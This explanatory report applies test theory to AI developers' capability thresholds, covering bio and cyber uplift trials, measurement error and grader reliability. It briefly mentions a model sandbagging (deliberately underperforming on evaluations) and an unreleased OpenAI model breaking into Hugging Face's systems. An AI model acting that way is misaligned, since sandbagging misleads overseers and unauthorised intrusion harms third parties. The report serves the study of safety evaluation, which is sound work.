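# Reliability and validity of AI capability thresholds: what the theory of test scores predicts, and where it fails for models that respond to being tested

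## Capability thresholds and the theory of test scores

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance in an AI developer's safety framework, that triggers safeguards or limits on scaling once a model reaches it. Typical thresholds concern help with making biological weapons, attacks on well-defended computer systems, and the automation of AI research itself. Nobody can measure such an ability directly, so developers run tests, and people then judge from the results and whatever else they know whether the model has crossed the threshold. The gate is the decision, based on this judgement, to proceed, add safeguards or stop.

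Psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological testing, deals with a very similar problem. A licensing body also has to infer an ability it cannot observe from a score that might have been different on another day, and then decide whether to pass the candidate. Over about a century, psychometricians have worked out how to describe the error in a score, what evidence should support a score before anyone relies on it, and how to choose a pass mark.

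### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first version of its framework in September 2023. It paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists eight developers whose policies set conditions for halting development. According to GovAI, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all built on such frameworks.

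OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit account of the steps. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and the rule is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if, given only a broad aim, it can plan a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

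OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one beforehand, a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. A test result above the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the finding, which also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the panel's recommendation.

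OpenAI took a model through all of these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did have this capability, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Two days later OpenAI released the model, having judged its safeguards sufficient. *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

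OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the threshold, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it: the early evidence on Astra, and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already close to that level, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

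Google DeepMind organises its policy around Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches the cyber level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift here means help beyond what an attacker could manage without generative AI. This version also introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company's "early warning evaluations" have "alert thresholds", and an alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then assess how close the model is and draw up a response. If they conclude that it is still far from the level, they may move the alert threshold. The company treats a model that has reached none of the levels as an acceptable risk for release and further development,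 so the policy depends heavily on negative findings being correct.

Anthropic's version leaves the most to judgement. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Since a rewrite in February, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It names four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other three concern novel weapons of the same kinds, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it believes it has crossed any of these thresholds. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final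 decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to determine whether a threshold has been crossed.

The research threshold is the closest to a numerical one. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. Applying it still requires judgment. In February 2026, under an earlier wording, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

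All three companies describe the threshold in words but collect much of their evidence as numbers. Test theory is about how to infer from numbers whether such a description is met.

### The true-score model

Suppose a learner takes a driving test in which the examiner gives a mark out of 100, and 75 is a pass. (Real driving tests mostly count faults, but the reasoning is the same.) On Tuesday she gets 78. On Wednesday, with a stricter examiner, a wet road and a van parked in the wrong place, she might have got 73. Neither mark has a better claim than the other to be *her* score. Classical test theory, which grew out of work that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, handles this by treating every result as a sum:

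X = T + E

X is the observed score, the result on one occasion. T is the true score, the average she would get over all equivalent occasions. These have the same standard and syllabus but different days, routes and examiners. E is the error, the amount by which this result is above or below that average. Testers can estimate T but can't observe it, because they can't test her endlessly, and she would improve along the way if they did.

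The theory requires that errors average zero over many occasions and are unrelated to the true score, so that weak drivers do not get systematically luckier days than strong ones. Both conditions follow more or less automatically from defining T as an average. The main assumption is that the occasions are equivalent. They have to be interchangeable, and when a tester compares two versions of a test, the errors on the two must be independent. The learner also has to be trying to pass each time. An AI model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, would still have a true score, but that score would be an average of its performances and not a measure of what it can do.

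Because T and E are unrelated, their variances (a standard measure of how spread out numbers are) simply add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, or Var(T) / Var(X). If the marks of a large group of learners have a variance of 100, and error accounts for 16 of it, the reliability is 84/100, or 0.84. The size of a typical error, called the standard error of measurement, is the square root of 16, or 4 marks.

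Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. If learners of similar ability take the same test and their true scores have a variance of only 9, the error variance is still 16, so reliability drops to 9/25, or 0.36. For the same reason, a benchmark that cleanly separates a weak model from a strong one may be poor at ranking two strong models from the same year.

### Validity, and a scale that reads five kilos low

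A man who weighs 103 kilos wants to know whether he can use a ladder rated for 100. His bathroom scale always reads five kilos low, and three weighings give 98.0, 98.1 and 97.9. Because the readings agree closely and are all under 100, he climbs the ladder even though he is over its limit.

In this model, his true score on the scale is his weight minus five kilos, because "true score" means only the long-run average of the instrument's readings. Subtracting the same five kilos from everybody leaves the variances unchanged, so the scale is as reliable as it would be without the fault. If he weighed himself a hundred more times, the average would estimate his true score more precisely but would still be about five kilos below his weight.

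The same scale is good for finding out whether he has lost two kilos since March, because the five kilos cancel out. Psychometricians therefore attach validity to a use of an instrument, not to the instrument itself. Validity is how far evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of a score. The score is supposed to reflect a construct, which is the ability that the test is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. For the driving test, the construct is something like the ability to drive safely alone. Examiners at a test centre surrounded by quiet streets could mark very consistently and still learn little about how a candidate would drive on a motorway at night.

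For AI models, the closest equivalent to the scale's five-kilo error is weak elicitation, which means not doing enough to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in written steps or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low. Such omissions tend to bias every run in the same direction, so repeating the test would not reveal them. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The error is also harder to detect than the scale's, which the man could find by borrowing another scale, because a developer has no known correct value to compare the result with.

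The cut score is the test result at or above which a model counts as having crossed the capability threshold, which is a level of ability. In a driving test, the threshold is being fit to drive alone and the cut score is 75, and someone has to argue that a mark of 75 corresponds to that ability. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest the frameworks come to cut scores, but reaching one prompts a closer look and doesn't settle whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers also have the opposite incentive from learner drivers, who want a high score, because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities means expense and delay for the developer.

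| Testing concept | In the driving test | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Ability to drive safely alone | The dangerous ability that the threshold describes |
| Observed score (X) | 78 on Tuesday | Share of tasks solved in one run |
| True score (T) | Average over all equivalent tests | Average over all equivalent runs and task sets, with the same elicitation |
| Error (E) | Examiner, weather, traffic | Randomness in the model's answers, choice of tasks, slips in grading |
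| Reliability | Share of the variance in marks due to real differences between learners | Share of the variance in scores due to real differences between models |
| Validity | Evidence that those who pass drive safely | Evidence that scores track what the model could do in real use or misuse |
| Cut score | 75 | A result, chosen in advance, that counts as crossing or prompts a review |

### What the theory predicts

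If capability thresholds behave like other test-based decisions, most disputes should arise near the cut score. If errors follow a bell curve with the typical error of 4 marks, a learner whose true score is 90 will almost never fail, but one whose true score is 76 will fail about 40% of the time despite deserving to pass. Likewise, models far below a threshold should cause little argument, and trouble should start as they get close. The trouble over Claude Opus 4.6 and the first announcement about Astra fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for the theory. Anthropic complained of subjective assessments, which are a different problem from noisy scores, and more testing of the same kind might not fix it.

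The theory also predicts that sound tests will sometimes disagree. If the learner with a true score of 76 takes two equally good tests with independent errors, she will pass one and fail the other 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Two tests of a model's cyber ability will disagree even more often if they measure somewhat different skills. Disagreement near the threshold therefore doesn't show that either test is flawed. Someone still has to combine the results, and the frameworks leave this to judgement rather than providing a formula.

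The last prediction, which the bathroom scale illustrates, is that a precise score may measure the wrong thing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that a model has already met a test's material in training, because a perfect score might then partly reflect memory. The company built a fresh set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the concern did not overturn the finding. OpenAI could not have learned this by rerunning the original benchmark.

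## Stating what a score is claimed to show

A learner who scores 78 on her driving test may drive alone on any road in the country, which is a lot to conclude from forty minutes around one town. Michael Kane, a psychometrician who began publishing on this problem in the early 1990s, wants testers to write out every step between the score and the decision before they defend any of it. He calls the written-out version an interpretation/use argument. For most tests it contains four inferences:

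- Scoring leads from what the learner did to a mark. It holds if the examiner noticed the faults and applied the rules correctly.
- Generalisation leads from this one mark to her true score.
- Extrapolation leads from the true score to driving outside the test: at night, on a motorway, with three friends in the back.
- Decision leads from an estimate of how she drives to a licence. It holds if 75 is a sensible place for the line and people can live with the mistakes it produces.

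The tester then looks for evidence on each inference, starting with the one most likely to fail. Good evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence on another.

The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score supports the claim that it can do textbook linear algebra fairly well, but hardly supports the claim that it reasons as well as a human expert. In such a case, they advise narrowing the claim rather than discarding the test.

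Samuel Messick, another psychometrician, described two general threats to a test's validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test without motorways does. Its scores can also depend on something that isn't part of the construct. A learner who has memorised the only route the test centre uses will score higher than her driving ability warrants, and one who panics when a stranger assesses her will score lower. One test can have both problems, and the errors may be in opposite directions.

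### What the biological threshold claims

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and its wording was much the same when Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025. OpenAI's High threshold is similar. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes it as meaningful assistance that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats.

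Both thresholds concern what a person can do with a model, and both imply a comparison with what that person could do otherwise. Anthropic compares with the tools available in 2023. A model's own score on a biology exam measures neither the joint performance nor the improvement over what the person could do otherwise. In Kane's form, the argument from a set of virology questions to the gate has roughly four steps. The graders marked the answers correctly. The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. A novice using the model would therefore get much further towards a real weapon than the same novice could have got in 2023. So the model needs stronger safeguards.

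Nearly all the difficulty is in the third statement. Developers have tried to support it in stages, starting with exam questions, then adding long design tasks, trials in which people write plans with and without a model, and most recently work in a real laboratory.

### From exam questions to written plans

Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 4 in a system card, the document a developer releases about a new model's abilities and risks. Most of the tests were meant to rule out the threshold capability, so a poor result would show that the model lacked it. A few harder tests could help rule it in, or show that the model had it.

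| Test | Level that Anthropic set beforehand | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | Beat experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long virology design tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72%, over five attempts |
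| Uplift trial with written plans | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |

These results support different conclusions, and some are less reliable than they look. Outside experts graded the 33 weapons questions by hand, and Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable, so the problem starts at Kane's first inference. The virology questions have a different problem, since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also beaten the experts on them even though Anthropic had judged it to be well below the threshold. Evidently, a model can outperform virologists on these questions and still, in Anthropic's view, be of limited use to a would-be attacker.

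An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic called trials of this kind "substantially weaker proxies" for a real attempt, since they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence of a determined attacker.

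The levels it set for this trial are also hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed that the upper level, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. No model could have reached that level if scores stop at 100%, but the system card doesn't give the range. Still, most developers had no comparable trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July table covering seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg also mention one that Meta ran for its older Llama 3.

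*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, which recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices who could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets those experts attempted.

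The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. The novices apparently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them, so a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help. The score may overstate how much the model helps unskilled users today, but users can get better at using it without any change to the model.

### From written plans to laboratory work

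None of these participants had to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using language models. They had a list of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they used safe stand-ins to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

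The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and even that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to complete more of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

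Completion rates of 5.2% against 6.6% don't prove that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. It recommends fixing in advance how large an effect would matter, then testing whether the data exclude it. Hong and colleagues didn't set up their trial that way, but the upper end of their interval gives some of the same information. For these novices and models, an average effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely, but a doubling is still quite possible.

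Participants in the computer study used models of the same generation, and that study's interval begins at 2.63, almost exactly where this one ends. The two studies differ too much in their participants, tasks and measures of success for a strict comparison. Even so, the gap is large, as one would expect if the written tests left out part of the construct. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some things are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

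Hong and colleagues also offer a less comforting explanation, that their participants may have been poor at getting help from the models. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded a picture. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. If participants were held back by a lack of skill with the models, using them more didn't fix it, and the trial can't show what a well-trained user would have achieved.

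### From laboratory work to actual harm

Even a laboratory trial falls far short of testing whether someone could produce a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, preferably undetected. They also split the work into separate tasks, which an attacker would have to join together, and simplified some of them. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because it lasted only eight weeks and its participants were working for an hourly wage and a bonus, whereas someone intent on mass murder might persist for years. Ho and Berg had expected that laboratory studies could err in either direction for reasons like these.

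We also can't infer a model's effect on a whole project from its effect on one task. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Hong and colleagues found no sign of this multiplication in their trial. They estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for success at their three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A real attempt would involve more steps, though, and nobody knows how strongly success at one step is correlated with success at the next.

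Extrapolation is therefore the weakest inference in the argument, and its last step is the weakest part because no one can run the experiment that would test it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was not sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. OpenAI wrote the same year that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

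### Deciding without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used before, including automated filters to block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model required these safeguards. It had decided after the previous release to introduce them early, so that they would be ready before they were needed and it could start improving them in use. After testing the model, it could not rule out that they were needed. It kept the option of removing them if further testing put the model below the threshold.

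This outcome followed naturally from Anthropic's policy at the time. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stricter standard applied to any model that reached a threshold, and also to any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. The second condition greatly reduces what the scores have to show. Anthropic needed only the mixed results in its system card to claim that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping a novice make a weapon. Claiming that the model could do so would have required evidence for every inference in the chain, including the final extrapolation. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged this too close to rule the capability out. It cleared Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 1.70.

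OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, says that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry anyway. The test results behind this rating were modest. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than its predecessors, all of which had beaten the human average. It scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert with a doctorate. Seven specialists who tried it for three to five hours each were impressed by its knowledge, but also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

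OpenAI acted because it expected small improvements to add up. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High and each new one was slightly better, so a model would eventually cross the threshold without any single step looking important. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, observed that the model performed much like o3 on the tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The analysis also noted a larger change, that OpenAI's case for safety depended for the first time on its safeguards and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5* records that the company soon gave its next main model the same rating for the same reason.

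Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, even though they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence of danger. These views are compatible because whether caution is the best response to such uncertainty depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which no biology test measures.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run "quickly and easily", so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

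This happens because easy tests measure abilities that a dangerous model would need but a much less dangerous one may also have. Similarly, a learner driver who fails the written theory exam isn't ready to drive, but one who passes may never have driven a car.

Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is above the threshold. A model above the threshold would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model below it would pass 80% of the time, because nearly all recent models do. If the new model fails, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) lowers the chance that it is above the threshold to about 10%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 34%.

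A harder test would separate the two cases better, but good ones take a long time. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 came out while participants were still working, and Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the results were published. Six days after the paper appeared, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results remained ambiguous, "especially because" more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. Anyone who uses a finished trial to judge a new model therefore has to make one more extrapolation, from the old model to the new one, and can't assume that the reassuring upper limit of 2.62 still holds.

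To shorten the wait, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with scores on ordinary benchmarks, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This is sensible as long as the benchmarks still separate models. Once every new model scores near the top, the method will predict nearly the same uplift for all of them.

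Since then, Anthropic has continued to act as though its strongest models are above the threshold for known weapons. In June 2026 it wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and treated Mythos 5 as having the capability. The model scored 56% on the virology questions where experts average 22.1%. On one of the long design tasks it scored 77%, compared with its predecessor's 81%. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards, and did not think the model had become less capable. This is Messick's second threat on a small scale, because the score depended on how thoroughly the model wrote out its answers as well as on its knowledge of biology.

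Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capability, and it used firmer wording for Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model has it. OpenAI has extended its High rating too, and *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes the first Instant model that the company treats as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic is now also uncertain about its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model can replace scarce, world-class experts. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence for the capability came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a strategy. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three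 teams with a plant disease specialist, and graders estimated that work of this kind would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Evidence against the capability came from five teams that used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic attacks. Close examination found critical gaps in all of their plans.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on this threshold for Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges the company to work with third parties to develop new tests for novel weapons and to run more evaluations with people.

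## Estimating the measurement error

When a developer reports that a model solved 70% of a set of tasks, readers need to know how different the figure might have been with other tasks, another run or another grader. This is Kane's second inference, from one score to the true score, and the step where statistics helps most. Evaluators often skip it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four state whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once.

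### From reliability to a margin of error

In the learner driver example, the typical error of 4 marks came from an assumed error variance of 16. A real examiner has to estimate this variance without seeing true scores or errors separately. The usual method is to give a group of learners two equivalent versions of the test. The errors on the two versions are unrelated, so the two sets of marks vary together only because of the learners' true scores. The covariance between the two sets therefore equals Var(T), and the correlation between them equals Var(T) / Var(X), which is the reliability.

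The standard error of measurement follows in two lines. Error variance is whatever part of the total variance does not come from true scores:

Var(E) = Var(X) × (1 − reliability)

Taking square roots gives:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed marks. With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 marks, as before. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a learner who scores 78 has an interval from about 70 to 86, with the pass mark of 75 well inside it.

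This method needs a large group of test-takers and two versions of the test, and a developer with one new model often has neither. But unlike a driving examiner, the developer can give the model the same test again without it remembering the first attempt.

### More runs or more items

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, ten times in each of twelve configurations. The configurations combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds per model and two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). Within a configuration, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart.

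Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but the scores still varied, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Lowering the temperature to zero also changed what the test measured. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

A model's total score can stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of GLM-5.1, whose overall scores had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet on 16 of the 32 test points, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. An evaluator who cares about one task, such as a complete attack on a simulated network, can learn little from a single attempt.

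Rerunning a test is cheap, but it reduces only part of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a larger pool of similar items. The variance in the model's results then has two parts. Between-item variance arises because the model finds some items easier than others. Within-item variance arises because it sometimes solves an item and sometimes fails the same one. With n items and K runs:

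standard error = √((between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n)

Suppose a model solves 70% of 20 items, with a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.06. (They add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, which is the variance of any pass-or-fail result with a 70% success rate.)

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 run | 20 | 0.102 |
| 20 items, 10 runs | 200 | 0.088 |
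| 20 items, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0.087 |
| 40 items, 1 run | 40 | 0.072 |
| 200 items, 1 run | 200 | 0.032 |

After one run, the 95% interval around a score of 70% is 50% to 90%. Nine more runs reduce the standard error by only about a seventh, and further runs can't bring it below 0.087. Using the same 200 attempts on 200 different items would cut it by two-thirds. But good items are expensive to write, especially for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had only two long virology design tasks for Claude Opus 4.

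The balance between the two parts differs from test to test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On the task about simple tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions. Rerunning the same questions would therefore help more with the logic task, and adding new questions would help more with the table task.

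Reruns are enough only if the evaluator wants to know how well the model does on these exact 20 items. Between-item variance then no longer contributes to the error, and ten runs reduce the standard error to 0.017. NIST calls performance on the exact items benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider pool generalized accuracy. A capability threshold concerns the wider pool, since an attacker won't stick to the tasks in the test. But evaluators mostly choose items by hand, and there is no list of all possible bioweapons tasks to sample from. The larger standard error therefore applies to an imagined pool of tasks resembling those in the test, and real attacks may not resemble them.

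Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 of the harder SWE-bench problems, with a threshold of more than 22.5 solved on average over ten runs. It reported an average of 21.24. If the variance divides between and within items in the same proportion as in the example above, the standard error is about 2.9 problems, more than twice the distance to the threshold. Averaging over ten runs removed most of the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but a different set of 45 similar problems could easily have put the score above the threshold. Anthropic had already met the security standard tied to this threshold, so the result had little practical effect.

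The formula also assumes that items are independent. If five tasks use the same simulated network, a model that misunderstands the network may fail all five, so the evaluator learns less than from five unrelated tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without.

Detecting a small difference between two models takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a gain of two percentage points required about 9 runs and detecting a gain of one point required about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

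### Splitting the error by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this reasoning to any number of error sources. It replaces the single error term E with a separate term for each facet, meaning anything about the test that could have been different, such as the items, runs, prompts, scaffolds or graders. The evaluator first estimates how much variance each facet contributes, for example by having several graders mark the same answers. The evaluator then calculates how large the error would be under different designs and chooses one.

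Suppose a model attempts long design tasks that graders mark out of 100. The evaluator finds an error variance of 100 from task to task, 25 from grader to grader, and 75 from everything else, such as one grader's dislike of one particular answer. For an average over several tasks, each marked by every grader:

error variance = 100 / tasks + 25 / graders + 75 / (tasks × graders)

With ten tasks and one grader, the standard error is 6.5 marks. Increasing the number of tasks to 100 reduces it only to 5.2, whereas keeping the ten tasks and adding two graders reduces it to 4.6. More tasks cannot shrink the middle term, because it does not contain the number of tasks, so the error from a single grader's strictness remains however many tasks the developer adds.

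This works for facets whose levels are interchangeable, so that averaging over them makes sense. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts items, reruns and equivalent wordings of a prompt in this group, and treats temperature and scoring method as fixed choices. Repeating a test under one fixed choice, however many times, doesn't show what results another would have given, so the paper recommends trying several and reporting the results side by side.

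Even the effects of question wording are hard to average out. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark usually contains one handwritten version of each question, so an evaluator can't tell a hard question from an awkwardly phrased one. They argue that such effects shift performance systematically, rather than adding the random noise that test theory assumes. Format can matter as much as wording. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the tests. The gaps did not all go in the same direction, so there is no standard correction.

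### AI graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade long answers, which makes the grader another facet of the measurement. Anand collected 350,000 judgments by nine AI graders, who scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, reliability with a single grader could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the benchmark contained. Three of the nine graders were included to test the method, and one of those was deliberately weak. With only the six current models as graders, the limit rose to 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8, which took five graders to reach.

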